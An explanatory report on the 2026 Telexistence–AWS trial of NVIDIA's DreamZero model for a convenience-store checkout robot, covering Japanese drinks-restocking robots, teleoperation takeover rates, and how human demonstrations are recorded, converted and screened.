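# The 2026 trial of AI store robots on Amazon's cloud, and the people who train them

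## What was tested, and what Amazon did

Telexistence is a Tokyo company that builds robots for convenience stores. In the spring of 2026, its engineers worked with scientists from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, to adapt an AI model to the TX-G2, a robot that Telexistence intends for the checkout counter. The chipmaker NVIDIA had published the model, DreamZero, in February 2026. DreamZero uses camera images and an instruction to generate the robot's next movements, together with a short video of what the cameras should show as the robot makes them. The team trained DreamZero further on recordings of two simple tasks, picking up a coloured block and picking up a bottle at a till, then tested it in a simulator and against recordings, but not on a robot in a store.

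The work grew out of the Physical AI Fellowship, a programme for robotics start-ups ("physical AI" is the industry's name for AI that controls machines). Amazon's *MassRobotics, AWS and NVIDIA announce second cohort of Physical AI Fellowship* (2026), published on 12 March, listed the nine companies for 2026, including Telexistence. The work was due to be demonstrated live at the Robotics Summit & Expo, a trade event in Boston on 27 and 28 May. Genki Sano, Telexistence's co-founder and chief technology officer, had a place in the fellows' showcase on the first afternoon. His page on the event's website, *Genki Sano*, mentions eight weeks of work with AWS's technical team, which would put the start around the beginning of April.

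Telexistence gave a short first account on 10 June in a Japanese press release, available on ASCII.jp as *テレイグジスタンス、Physical AI Fellowship 2026 成果発表*. AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store* gave the numbers in September. On 12 November, Human Resources Director, a trade magazine for personnel managers, covered the trial in *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?* (Owens, 2026). The headline overstates Amazon's part, because Telexistence's robots ran on AI before Amazon's scientists arrived, and nobody used DreamZero in a store. The text under the headline is more accurate: "Amazon supplied the computing and the expertise."

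### Who supplied what

Telexistence supplied the robot and the recordings. It designs its own hardware, trains its own models and operates the robots in shops. In its June release on ASCII.jp, it argues that this gives it real-world data that academic laboratories cannot get. The claim is part of a recruitment pitch, but it is plausible because few research groups have robots working in a commercial chain.

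NVIDIA supplied the model and made the chips in the AWS servers that ran it. It is unclear how much of the work NVIDIA's own engineers did. The June release describes a joint implementation by Telexistence, NVIDIA and AWS teams. AWS describes a partnership between Telexistence and the AWS Generative AI Innovation Center, a group of scientists and engineers who build AI systems with AWS's customers. It mentions NVIDIA mainly as the maker of the model and the hardware.

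The fellowship's terms are clearer about AWS's contribution. According to Amazon, each company works with AWS scientists and engineers, and the benefits include $200,000 in AWS credits. NVIDIA adds training courses, developer tools and discounts. MassRobotics, a robotics hub in Boston, offers workshop and testing space and introductions to investors and customers. Telexistence (2026) announced that it was the first and only Japanese company among the nine. The others work on farm machinery, construction and wearable robots, among other things. A first group, which included Bedrock Robotics, a maker of self-driving construction equipment, had gone through the programme in autumn 2025. Bedrock's co-founder Tom Eliaz credited specialists from AWS and NVIDIA with help on the company's hardest problems, in Amazon's *MassRobotics expands Physical AI Fellowship with AWS and NVIDIA* (2025).

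This is also a way for AWS to win customers. A start-up that builds its training system on AWS's servers has a reason to stay after its credits run out, and AWS ends its September post by inviting other companies to hire the Innovation Center. In October, AWS released open-source tools for robot makers that connect to NVIDIA's and cover much the same ground as the Telexistence project, including making synthetic data, training, simulation, installation on machines, and improvement from the data those machines collect (최, 2026, *AWS, 제조·물류용 '피지컬 AI 툴체인' 공개⋯엔비디아 스택 결합*). Amazon is a supplier to the Telexistence project. The shops belong to Japanese chains, and the robots are different from those in Amazon's own warehouses, such as the cart-moving Proteus (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*).

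### How people train such a robot

Engineers train a policy to control a checkout robot instead of programming each movement by hand. The policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done under human control.

Telexistence collects its demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance, usually with a headset and hand controllers. The company has also promoted teleoperation for years as a way to staff shops. Owens recounts that when Telexistence launched a shelf-stacking robot called the Model-T, it said store staff could work from anywhere with an internet connection. A later drinks-restocking robot, the TX SCARA, sometimes misplaced a bottle or knocked one over. NVIDIA describes remote operators on standby who took manual control through a virtual-reality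 system when this happened, so that shop staff did not have to stop what they were doing. Telexistence agreed to provide its teleoperation data to Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose models for robots, so that policies could learn to correct these mistakes without a person.

A large model needs more examples than one retail robot can provide, so engineers usually start with a model already trained on other robots. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own machine or task. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team started from a version trained on a different manufacturer's robot, the AgiBot G1.

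A simulator is software that computes how a virtual robot and the objects around it would move, and draws what the robot's cameras would show. A policy can fail repeatedly in a simulator without breaking any real bottles, but the virtual robot never matches the physical one exactly.

The trial was meant to compare two kinds of policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. A world action model (WAM), such as DreamZero, predicts future camera images and movements together.

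### The question, and the comparison AWS did not publish

Telexistence already uses VLAs. The trial was meant to test whether DreamZero would, in AWS's words, "actually outperform the VLA models already working in production".

It was reasonable to expect a world model to help. AWS argues that a policy can cope with new situations only as far as it can anticipate the results of its own actions, and that a VLA has no explicit picture of what happens next. A model that has to predict the next camera images must learn something about how bottles slide and bags fold, and that knowledge should carry over to the robot's movements. In the June release on ASCII.jp, Telexistence admitted that with its own VLA the robot was too slow for practical use and still moved jerkily, and that moving an object by a few centimetres could make it less accurate. The company expects a larger and more varied set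 of data to fix the loss of accuracy, but does not know how much data that would take. It hopes that a world model will help robots deal with events they have not met before.

A direct test of DreamZero against a VLA would give both policies the same task and starting positions, let each try many times, and count the successes. AWS reports no such result. The team did compare four versions of DreamZero in the simulator, where the best succeeded in 45% of its attempts at the block task. Without a VLA's score on the same task, readers can't tell whether DreamZero is better or worse for Telexistence. No simulator existed for the bottle task, so the team measured how closely the predicted movements matched recorded human ones. It could have scored a VLA against the same recordings, but AWS gives no figure for that either.

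The baseline is a little unclear. AWS says VLAs are already in production and handle several tasks at the cashier's counter. Three months earlier, Telexistence presented its checkout VLA as research in progress and called getting it to work on a physical robot a milestone.

In its introduction, AWS credits world action models in general with "steadier, more capable manipulation", but none of the tests in the post measures steadiness or capability against a VLA. Sano said that the company came away with "a clear, evidence-based read on where DreamZero helps". That may well be true, since Telexistence knows how its own VLAs perform and could make the comparison privately. The published results show that engineers can adapt DreamZero to a new robot in weeks and that the adapted model can do part of a simple task in simulation, but they don't show whether a shop robot would work better with it.

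### The four stages

Most of the team's effort went into building a pipeline, a chain of steps that takes in raw recordings and ends with a tested model. AWS gives the stages in this order:

1. Data conversion. The team had simulated and real episodes (an episode is one recorded attempt at a task) in two versions of a format called LeRobot. DreamZero reads neither, so the team converted everything to NVIDIA's GEAR format and rescaled the video from the three cameras, one on the head and one on each wrist, to a consistent resolution.
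2. Curation. Human reviewers and an automated system of AI models that analyse video went through the recordings, looking for episodes too poor to learn from.
3. Fine-tuning. The team trained DreamZero on the converted recordings, using a single AWS server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips.
4. Evaluation and benchmarking. The team checked how training error fell, looked over the videos the model generated, and compared its predicted movements with human ones joint by joint. For the block task it also ran closed-loop tests, in which the model's own movements change what it sees next, so that errors can build up. These took place in a simulator called Genie Sim 3.0, with another AI model judging success. Separately, the team timed DreamZero on two types of server.

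The stages depend on one another. A bad recording that gets through curation becomes an example of how to do the job, and no amount of computing in the third stage corrects it. Sano's list of what the company gained from the trial consists largely of these parts, and AWS similarly says the evaluation system can be reused for other robots and models. That claim is fair, and the post supports it better than it supports any claim about DreamZero's merits.

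AWS states that all the figures come from the team's own internal testing. The people who adapted the model also chose the tasks and ran the tests, and AWS, which published the results, sells the computing they used. The post also reports that a version of DreamZero trained on Telexistence's real recordings never succeeded in the simulator. A company that wanted only an advertisement would have left that out, so its inclusion makes the published figures easier to trust, but the VLA score is still missing.

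### The shop in the opening paragraph

AWS begins its post by asking the reader to imagine a Tokyo convenience store where a robot scans and bags the shopping and restocks the shelves. AWS says this is what happens when a world model on its cloud lets a robot imagine before it acts, and adds, "It's what Telexistence is doing right now." Someone who read only this opening would think that DreamZero was serving customers.

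The tests further down instead used a simulator and stored recordings, because DreamZero was too large to run on a computer on the robot or in the shop and had to run in a data centre. AWS lists "evaluation without an edge deployment", meaning without such a local computer, as one of the difficulties. The model's movements had effects only in the simulator, where the task was picking up coloured blocks. For the trial's one shop task, the bottle at the till, the team only compared the model's predictions with what human operators had already done.

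Telexistence's June release on ASCII.jp distinguishes more clearly between the VLA and DreamZero. It includes a film of a physical humanoid at a checkout counter, picking up bottles, rice balls and snacks with both arms and bagging them without help from a remote operator. A single VLA controlled that robot. The release covers DreamZero under a separate heading and describes what it did as prediction, in simulation and from teleoperation recordings. AWS does not say which model ran the live demonstration in Boston, but it was more likely a VLA, since the team had no way to run DreamZero on a robot.

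AWS also writes that Telexistence is developing humanoids that scan, bag and pick from shelves "in live stores, every day". This seems to conflict with the company's own statements. Telexistence (2025) announced a partnership with Seven-Eleven Japan to develop a VLA-driven humanoid called Astra, with a target of putting it in stores in 2029, and in June 2026 the company still said its checkout robot was too slow for practical use. Humanoids may be collecting data or running trials in some shops, and AWS may have meant this. The Telexistence robots in regular use in Japanese stores restock drinks, and the newest of them, the TX GHOST, is due in FamilyMart shops across the country from January 2027, according to Telexistence (2026).

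## The robots already working in Japanese convenience stores

Convenience store staff usually restock drinks from a chilled back room, loading the cabinets from behind, and the work is cold and heavy. Telexistence has had a robot, the TX SCARA, doing this job since November 2021, according to Microsoft's *Telexistence Deploys AI and Remote-Controlled Robots in 300 Convenience Stores, Utilizing Azure* (2025). Telexistence put the first one to work around the clock in the FamilyMart at Japan's economy ministry. SCARA stands for Selective Compliance Assembly Robot Arm, a compact type of arm that fits into a narrow space.

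### How the drinks robot works

NVIDIA, whose chips the robot uses, described how it works in August 2022. The arm travels along a track behind the shelves while several cameras scan each one. One AI model recognises the drinks to determine what belongs on which shelf, and another detects which parts of the display are running low.

Telexistence's cloud software then uses past sales to rank which drinks the robot should restock most urgently. It also records the name and number of the items the robot stocks, with the date and time. Each bottle the robot puts out replaces one that a customer took, so the retailer can use these records to see what sold, when, and in what quantity, as Sano told Microsoft.

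To place a drink, the robot plans a path for the arm. A third model tracks the arm's movement so that the robot can set the bottle down in the gap between the drinks on either side, and a fourth checks whether anything has fallen over or off the shelf. If something has, the robot needs a takeover, in which a remote operator fixes the problem and then lets the robot carry on.

The TX SCARA of 2022 was quite different from DreamZero and the checkout VLA, which learn whole movements from demonstrations. It had several small models, and the training that NVIDIA describes was mainly for recognising objects. Engineers took ready-made networks and trained them further on labelled real-world data and more than 80,000 simulated images, so that the robot could detect drinks of any colour or texture in any light. The models ran on a computer inside the robot. This approach suits a drinks cabinet because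 bottles and cans are rigid and the shelves don't move.

The newer TX GHOST does the same job. According to Telexistence's *AIロボット「TX GHOST」を全国のファミリーマート店舗へ2027年1月から本格導入開始* (2026), it can put out up to about 1,800 drinks a day, or one every 48 seconds around the clock. FamilyMart will install it with a "smart shelf", a digital stock rack that staff load and the robot empties. Staff scan the first bottle of each product as they load it. The software then tracks where each product is and shows staff how many more of each drink to bring. Different products can share a space on the rack, so staff don't have to sort the stock first.

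### Three hundred stores

The figure most often reported for these robots is 300, which is a number of stores. In August 2022, Telexistence and FamilyMart announced that they would start putting the TX SCARA into 300 FamilyMart stores that month. In March 2025, Microsoft wrote of about 300 convenience stores. That October, the news site Rest of World, in a passage quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, put the figure at over 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores in Tokyo. None of these sources gives the number of robots, but it is probably similar, since one arm on a track can serve a whole drinks cabinet.

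The figures show little growth. The 2022 plan was for 300 FamilyMart stores alone, but the 2025 count includes another chain, so FamilyMart may still have been short of its target that year. Since then, Telexistence has reported pilots of the GHOST at selected 7-Eleven stores in Tokyo.

FamilyMart has about 16,500 stores, according to FinWave Japan's *ファミリーマートが新型POSレジを全国約16,500店に導入、レジ業務1日2割削減へ* (2026), so 300 would be less than 2% of them. The rollout that begins in January 2027 could raise that share. The chain's press office told J-CASTニュース, for *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026), that the robots would go to stores across the country that want one, although some English-language coverage suggested that every store would get one.

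### How often a person has to step in

In August 2022 Telexistence put the TX SCARA's rate of autonomous work at 98%, but it is unclear what the company was counting. NVIDIA wrote that the system restocks drinks automatically more than 98% of the time, which most naturally means that at least 98 attempts in 100 succeed. The South China Morning Post reported in *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan* that the robots can work without human assistance 98% of the time, which could just as well refer to hours. A robot that ran by itself for 23.5 hours and under an operator's control for half an hour would score 98%, however many bottles it placed.

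Rest of World reported in October 2025 that operators in Manila stepped in about 4% of the time, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. If both percentages measured the same thing, the robots needed at least twice as much help in 2025 as Telexistence claimed in 2022.

The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The manufacturer gave the first when it announced the rollout, before the robots had reached most of the 300 stores. The second comes from reporting on the firm that supplies the operators, after years of use in shops, and it could refer to drinks, hours or something else. An operator may also step in before the robot has failed, which would raise the takeover rate without lowering the success rate.

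The number of takeovers depends on what the 4% measures. Telexistence estimates that a busy store has to restock more than 1,000 drinks a day. If a store restocks exactly 1,000 and the 4% is a share of drinks, it would need 40 takeovers a day, and 300 such stores would need 12,000. The 98% figure, also applied per drink, would mean at most 20 takeovers a day per store and 6,000 in all. If the 4% is a share of time instead, an operator would control each robot for about 58 minutes a day, but the number of takeovers would be unknown.

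The per-drink reading seems to give too many takeovers. About 60 people do this work, so 12,000 takeovers a day would mean 200 each, or about one every two and a half minutes of an eight-hour shift, even if nobody took a day off. That is possible, but in the passage Human Progress quotes, someone puts on a headset only "occasionally", when a robot has dropped a can. Many stores also sell less than a busy one, which would lower the total.

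Neither percentage seems to include help from people in the shop. *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) collects online reactions to the rollout, including one from a person who claimed to have worked with the robot. The commenter wrote that it "bugs out a lot" and that each fix involved using an iPad or calling someone. NVIDIA had said that staff would not need to drop what they were doing. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, and this one may be about an older machine. Still, a shop owner would want to know how often the robot interrupts the staff, which a remote takeover rate does not measure.

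### Training the robot to pick up fallen bottles

Most takeovers that Telexistence describes involve a drink that has tipped over inside the shelf. A bottle can fall in so many ways that engineers can't write a recovery routine for each. On 25 June 2025, Telexistence (2025) announced a partnership with Physical Intelligence that is meant to solve this. Physical Intelligence trains its VLAs on the takeover recordings, Telexistence puts the resulting policies on robots in working stores, and data from those robots goes into the next round of training.

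The plan makes sense because each takeover demonstrates how to handle the kind of case the robot gets wrong. The operator has to step in anyway, so collecting the examples adds little work.

Neither company appears to have published a result for the drinks robot. A February post by Physical Intelligence (2026) about work with its partners covered two other companies. Weave Robotics, whose robots fold laundry, found that including its own data in the model's initial training halved the number of times a person had to step in and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, showed one working a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. These results suggest that data from working robots can reduce the need for human help, though folding a shirt on a table is a different task from picking up a bottle lying at the back of a fridge.

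The best evidence on the drinks robot comes from Telexistence's announcement of the nationwide rollout. In November 2026, almost 17 months after the partnership began, the company still gave righting a fallen drink as its example of a job for remote operators. It may have automated some recoveries by then, but it did not report a takeover rate and said only that the GHOST does most of the stocking by itself. It also said that it now uses takeover recordings to develop a model in-house. Telexistence expects people to step in less as the robots gain experience, but it has not yet published figures that would show this.

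### What a shop gets out of it

FamilyMart says the first stores to try the new system spent about 70% less time each day managing and restocking drinks. The only drinks job left for staff is loading the smart shelf, which presumably takes up the remaining 30% of the time. In 2022 Telexistence put the saving at one to three hours per store per day.

Many of the commenters Master Blaster quotes were unimpressed, mainly because a person still has to fill the rack that the robot takes stock from, and could fill the fridge directly. They are partly right, and the work of filling the rack explains why the saving is 70% and not 100%. But a person who fills the fridge directly has to keep coming back to check what has run out, while the robot tops it up all day from one delivery.

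Others complained that the robot is slow, but it can handle 1,800 drinks a day, which is more than even a busy store needs. Its maximum rate is only 75 drinks an hour, so it could fall behind on a hot afternoon. Prioritizing the best-selling drinks helps when that happens.

The cost is a more serious objection. One commenter, who claimed to own two FamilyMart franchises, thought that installation costs 1.2 million yen and said that most stores make less than 100,000 yen a month in net profit. If both figures are right, installation would take more than a year's profit at most stores. FamilyMart has not confirmed the price. Under the 2022 arrangement, the chain paid Telexistence a monthly fee covering the robot's work, its maintenance and the remote operators. If each store can decide whether to have a robot, it matters a great deal who pays from 2027.

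The chains say they need the robots because they can't find enough staff. Gioino (2026), in *'No one's raising their hand'*, reports that Japan's population fell for the 14th year in a row in 2024, and that forecasters expect the country to have almost 15 million fewer people of working age in 20 years' time. In a 2024 Reuters/Nikkei survey, Japanese companies gave labour shortages as their main reason for turning to automation and AI. A robot that is slower than a person can still be worth having if no one is available to work the shift. But the franchise owner complained about soaring labour costs, and for a shop with that problem, the robot has to cost less than the wages it saves.

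FamilyMart wants staff to spend some of those hours at the till. AdverTimes' *コンビニ“あるある”「レジに人がいない」問題の改善も狙う ファミマが明かした「飲料補充ロボット」で生まれる“時間の使い道* (2026) explains that customers sometimes wait to pay because staff are restocking, and that the chain hopes to shorten the wait.

### Robots at the checkout

Telexistence is also trying to automate part of the work at the till. Its humanoid bagged shopping in a demonstration in June 2026, according to Robot Today's *Teleexistence reveals humanoid's success in autonomous convenience store bagging*, but there is no sign that any Telexistence humanoid serves paying customers yet.

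The job is much harder than restocking drinks. A customer may put a bottle, a rice ball and a bag of crisps on the counter in any order and position, and some of these crush easily. Taking 48 seconds per item is fine in a back room at night, but would be far too slow at a till with the customer waiting.

Seven-Eleven Japan has the most definite plan for a humanoid, which is to have Astra in stores in 2029. The chain and Telexistence will first look for jobs worth automating and check that automation helps, while developing hardware for the shops and collecting large sets of recordings to train a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Telexistence says its drinks robots already collect data on a large scale, and that Seven-Eleven's more than 20,000 stores will add to it. The AI Robot Association, an industry and university group whose leadership includes Toyota and Telexistence, is to help with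 the data.

It is unclear how much the existing recordings will help. They come from a single arm that moves bottles and cans in a fridge, and Astra will need to handle everything else a convenience store sells. This may be why the plan includes so much new data collection.

By 2029 Astra will also have competition. In September 2026 FamilyMart began installing new tills in all of its roughly 16,500 stores. Staff can switch them to self-service, and the chain expects them to cut daily till work by 20%, FinWave Japan reports. A checkout robot would have to be better than letting customers scan and bag their own shopping. Alcohol and tobacco sales still need a member of staff, but a robot that only bags goods would not change that. CP AI Robotics, which operates mainly in Thailand, wants to bring its humanoid, the C1, to Japanese convenience stores as early as 2027, according to News On Japan's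 *Humanoid Robots Set to Enter Japanese Convenience Stores*. The company says the C1 can restock shelves, bag shopping and talk to customers in more than 20 languages.

Robots already serve customers elsewhere in Asia. *Hong Kong's first robot-run convenience stores draw curious shoppers* (CNA, 2026) reports that the Beijing company Galbot opened three stores in Hong Kong in September 2026 where a humanoid takes orders around the clock. Galbot's design makes the job easier than it is for Telexistence's robots, which have to fit into shops laid out for people. *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, 2026) described the plan for the first Galbot store as a portable capsule that one robot runs alone, fetching items from its own shelves.

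AgiBot, the Shanghai company that makes the G1, ran a test closer to the Japanese plans on 2 and 3 November 2026, when six of its G2 robots worked for 24 hours in an operating convenience store in Shanghai. Their tasks ranged from stocking shelves to preparing food, according to Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026). Two of the six did not perform well enough to be kept on, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

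## How human demonstrations are recorded and screened

The drinks robot works out its own path to a gap on the shelf, but the TX-G2 has to learn its movements from people because the objects on a checkout counter vary too much for engineers to plan each grasp in advance. It would also learn an operator's mistakes, so someone has to check the recordings before training starts.

### From a hand movement to a stored episode

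AWS does not describe the equipment that Telexistence's operators use, but systems for steering humanoids have a lot in common. In *Data Collection for Humanoid Robot Control*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Turku in Finland, Patronen (2026) set up such a system from free software and recorded a simulated robot picking up a cylinder and putting it in a basket.

To make the robot pick up a bottle, the operator reaches out while wearing a headset that shows the view from the robot's head camera. The headset and its controllers track the position of each hand. Each motor in the robot's arm can only turn one joint to a given angle, so the software calculates which angles would put the robot's gripper where the operator's hand is. This is known as inverse kinematics. For the robot that Patronen used, it gives seven angles per arm: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at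 the wrist. The software sends these to the motors as commands and repeats the calculation as the hand moves.

For each joint, the computer stores the angle the software commanded, called the action, and the angle the joint actually reached, called the state. They differ when the operator moves faster than the motors can follow, or when the robot is carrying something or has hit an obstacle. In training, the policy learns to output actions and uses the states to learn how the arm responded, including effects a camera can easily miss, such as that of a full bottle's weight.

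Cameras on the head and both wrists film the attempt. Patronen's simulated robot had the same camera arrangement as Telexistence's. The head camera covers the whole counter, and a wrist camera can still show the gripper closing when the arm blocks the view from above. The operator also depends on these cameras. Because of a wrong default setting, Patronen's headset at first showed the wrist views instead of the head view, which made the robot hard to steer. It helps that the operator and the policy share the same view, because the operator can't rely on anything that the cameras won't show the policy later.

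Most systems save about 30 frames a second, each with the actions, the states and one image from each camera. At that rate, a ten-second bottle pick recorded by three cameras produces 300 frames and 900 images. The episode also includes a written description of the task, so that the policy can connect the words with the movement. After each episode, someone puts the objects back in place and the operator starts again.

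### Converting the recordings for DreamZero

The team had to convert its episodes from the LeRobot format, which belongs to a free robotics library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The simulated episodes were in version 2.1 and the real ones in version 3.0. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, version 2.1 gives each episode its own files. Version 3.0 packs many episodes into each file, because millions of small files are slow to handle, and keeps an index of where each episode starts and ends. Both store the joint angles in tables and the images as video.

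DreamZero reads data in GEAR, an NVIDIA format. GEAR is probably close to the older LeRobot version, since LoongForge's *Quick Start*, a guide to training DreamZero, starts from LeRobot version 2 data. If so, the real recordings needed more rearranging than the simulated ones.

Rearranging files is fairly easy, but the converter also has to preserve what each number means. A frame stores the joint angles as a plain list, and only a number's place in the list shows which joint it belongs to. In the software that Patronen used, the left hand's joints come in the order thumb, middle finger, index finger, and the right hand's in the order thumb, index finger, middle finger. A converter that assumed the same order for both hands would swap the index and middle fingers on one hand, but the file would still look valid.

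A converter can also lose information. The one in Patronen's thesis dropped the positions of the simulated objects, and it supported only one type of robot hand until Patronen edited the code. Patronen also warns that a dataset that converts without errors may still fail when someone tries to use it.

The images also need processing. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's paper on DreamZero, explains that the model joins all the camera views into a single picture. This is probably why Telexistence's team had to bring the three video streams to a consistent resolution. For its own recordings, NVIDIA sampled the movements 30 times a second and the video only five times. If Telexistence's team did the same with recordings made at 30 frames a second, DreamZero received one image in six.

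### Learning by imitation

Engineers call this way of training a robot imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the computer gives the model one recorded moment at a time, and the model outputs a movement. The computer then adjusts the model's parameters to bring that movement closer to the operator's. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average of

‖π(o, c) − a‖²

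over all recorded frames. Here o stands for the camera images and joint angles, c for the instruction, a for the operator's action and π(o, c) for the policy's. DreamZero has a more complicated objective, because it predicts video as well, but it also learns to match recorded movements.

This formula doesn't measure whether the bottle ended up in the bag, so an episode in which the operator picked up the wrong bottle has as much influence as a successful one.

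The formula also covers only the situations that operators happened to record, so small mistakes can grow, a problem engineers call compounding error. If the policy moves the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the next camera image shows the gripper where a skilled operator rarely put it. The policy has few examples of that position, so its next movement is likely to be worse. After several such movements, the robot is in a situation that no demonstration covered.

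If a robot never recovers from a serious slip, the time it spends off course grows roughly with the square of the task's length, as long as slips are rare. For example, a robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping at each step of a 300-step task would slip in about 26% of its attempts and spend an average of 41 steps per attempt off course. If it recovered immediately every time, the average would be 0.3 steps. In a task twice as long, the average without recovery would rise to 149 steps, because the robot would have more chances to slip and more time left afterwards.

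This is a worst case, because real policies do recover from some slips, but it explains why a policy can match the operators closely on stored recordings and still fail when it controls the robot. Handling a bottle leaves more room for error than tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key, where Ye and colleagues acknowledge that DreamZero shares the usual limits of behaviour cloning.

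Demonstrations of recovery help with this. If an operator knocks a bottle, steadies it and carries on, the policy gets an example of what to do after a slip. The takeover recordings from the drinks robots are valuable for the same reason. Such recoveries make a recording's quality harder to judge, since an episode with a fumble may look poor to a reviewer and still contain some of the most useful seconds in the dataset. AWS does not list fumbles as defects, so the reviewers may have accepted them.

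### Where the simulated demonstrations came from

For the block task, the team also had demonstrations from Genie Sim 3.0, the simulator in which it later tested the model. The paper *Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make them. A person can put on a headset and steer the virtual robot, much as they would a physical one, or software can produce the whole demonstration.

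In the automatic method, a program sets up the scene and looks up several possible grasps for each object. It rules out any that the arm can't reach or that would cause a collision. A motion planner calculates a path for one of the remaining grasps, the simulator carries it out, and another program checks the result. If the attempt failed, the software resets the scene and tries the next grasp. It can repeat this for thousands of scenes with different lighting, layouts and starting positions.

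Neither AWS nor Yin and colleagues say which method produced the block-picking demonstrations. The automatic method seems likelier, because the simulator's developers use human operators mainly for long, complicated tasks. It would also explain why AWS describes the simulated data as clean, since demonstrations from a motion planner contain no hesitations, colour mix-ups or human hands in the picture.

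If software made these demonstrations, human operators contributed less than it seems to the trial's best result, the 45% success rate of a model trained on simulated data. People would still have contributed the earlier training, and they also built the simulator.

Yin and colleagues also tested how many demonstrations a policy needs. They fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, to pick out objects by colour, and ran it on a physical AgiBot G1. It scored 0.53 out of 1 when trained on 200 real episodes and 0.73 when trained on 500. With simulated episodes, it scored 0.60 after training on 500 and 0.85 after training on 1,500. Telexistence had 183 real episodes of its block task, and its reviewers rejected half of them, leaving about 90, less than half of the smallest set in that test. The comparison is rough because the model and robot were different, but it suggests that Telexistence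 would have had too little data even if every recording had been good.

### How much people contributed

The people who steered Telexistence's robot supplied only the last part of what DreamZero learned from humans. NVIDIA built the model on Wan2.1, a video generator that turns a still image into a clip and was trained on a vast amount of web video. Ye and colleagues don't say how much. Most of the people who filmed those videos presumably didn't know they were helping to train a robot.

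NVIDIA then added about 500 hours of teleoperation on AgiBot G1 robots in 22 places, including homes, restaurants, supermarkets and offices. Each day, operators received a printed sheet of tasks for their area, such as a kitchen or a checkout counter. For each episode, they chose three broad tasks to do in sequence, such as tidying a table or returning shopping baskets. A task came off the sheet once it had appeared in 50 episodes, so operators had to keep thinking of new ones. The average episode lasted about 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 smaller actions, or roughly 300,000 actions across the 7,200 episodes.

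Ye and colleagues tested whether this variety helped. They trained one version of DreamZero on 500 hours of varied recordings and another on 500 hours of just 70 tasks, repeated many times in similar arrangements. On simple pick-and-place jobs in new surroundings, the version trained on varied recordings got 50% of the way through the task on average, compared with 33% for the other.

Telexistence's recordings are much more repetitive. This is normal for fine-tuning, and NVIDIA's fine-tuning sets also covered one task each: 12 hours of packing fruit, 33 hours of folding shirts and 40 hours of clearing tables. AWS gives the number of Telexistence's episodes but not their length, so the amounts are hard to compare.

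For the checkout task, the team cut 692 episodes into 1,395 segments, about two per episode, in which the robot picks up a bottle. This lets the team train on that action without the scanning and bagging around it. AWS does not explain whether a person or a program decided where each pick began and ended, or how.

| Stage | What the model learned from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 video generator | Video from the web | Not stated |
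| NVIDIA's robot training | Teleoperation of AgiBot G1 robots in 22 places | About 500 hours, 7,200 episodes |
| Block task, real | Teleoperation of Telexistence's robot | 183 episodes before screening |
| Block task, simulated | Teleoperation or automatic planning in Genie Sim 3.0 | Not stated |
| Checkout task | Teleoperation of Telexistence's robot | 692 episodes, 1,395 bottle picks |

The table may leave out a large contribution. AWS says its team started from the "DROID-AgiBot checkpoint" of DreamZero. DROID is a public dataset with more than 70,000 demonstrations, according to Yin and colleagues. NVIDIA's paper describes one version of DreamZero trained on DROID and another trained on the AgiBot recordings. Either AWS used the name loosely, or its team had a version trained on both, in which case many more people helped to teach it.

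### How the AI reviewer screens a recording

AWS calls the automated screening the project's "breakthrough". It gives three examples of faults in a recording: the robot sits idle, it picks up a block of the wrong colour, or a human hand enters the picture. These are probably why the reviewers rejected 91 of the 183 block-picking episodes, as Owens writes, but AWS lists them only as typical faults and does not count how many episodes had each one.

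The three faults harm training in different ways. An idle stretch teaches the policy to stay still, and a robot that stays still sees the same image a moment later, so it is likely to stay still again. A wrong colour weakens the link between the instruction and the movement, since the text describes a blue block and the video shows the robot taking a purple one. A stray hand is a particular problem for a model like DreamZero, which also learns to generate the video and may predict hands that aren't there.

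In the first phase, the AI reviewer splits each video into 30-second clips. A model that AWS calls the Movement Agent checks whether the robot is active, and an Environment Agent looks for anything unusual in the scene, such as a hand. The system marks a demonstration as low quality if the robot was inactive for more than 60 seconds or the Environment Agent found an anomaly. In the second phase, it combines the inactivity result with a judgement on whether the robot completed the task, and passes or fails the whole demonstration.

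Sixty seconds is a generous limit for a task as short as picking up a block, since an episode with 50 seconds of stillness would pass the idle check. AWS does not explain how precisely the Movement Agent measures idle time. If it classifies each clip as a whole, a clip with 20 seconds of stillness and ten of movement could count as active. For DreamZero's original training, NVIDIA instead filtered out the idle movements themselves, which can save the useful part of an episode.

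The check for hands suits a laboratory better than a shop. At a real checkout, customers put down their shopping, reach for their bags and hold out their phones to pay. A filter that rejects every recording with a hand in it would throw away much of what a shop robot records and leave the policy with no examples of how to behave when a customer reaches across the counter. The published screening figures cover only the block task, and AWS does not say whether anyone screened the 692 checkout episodes or how many passed.

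Some parts of such a system are now available to anyone. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), released in July, added models that judge whether a robot has succeeded, and automatic labelling of datasets by AI models that read images and text. AWS also wants to use its own system to judge a robot's attempts, so that a policy can learn by trial and error.

### Whether the AI and the human reviewers agreed

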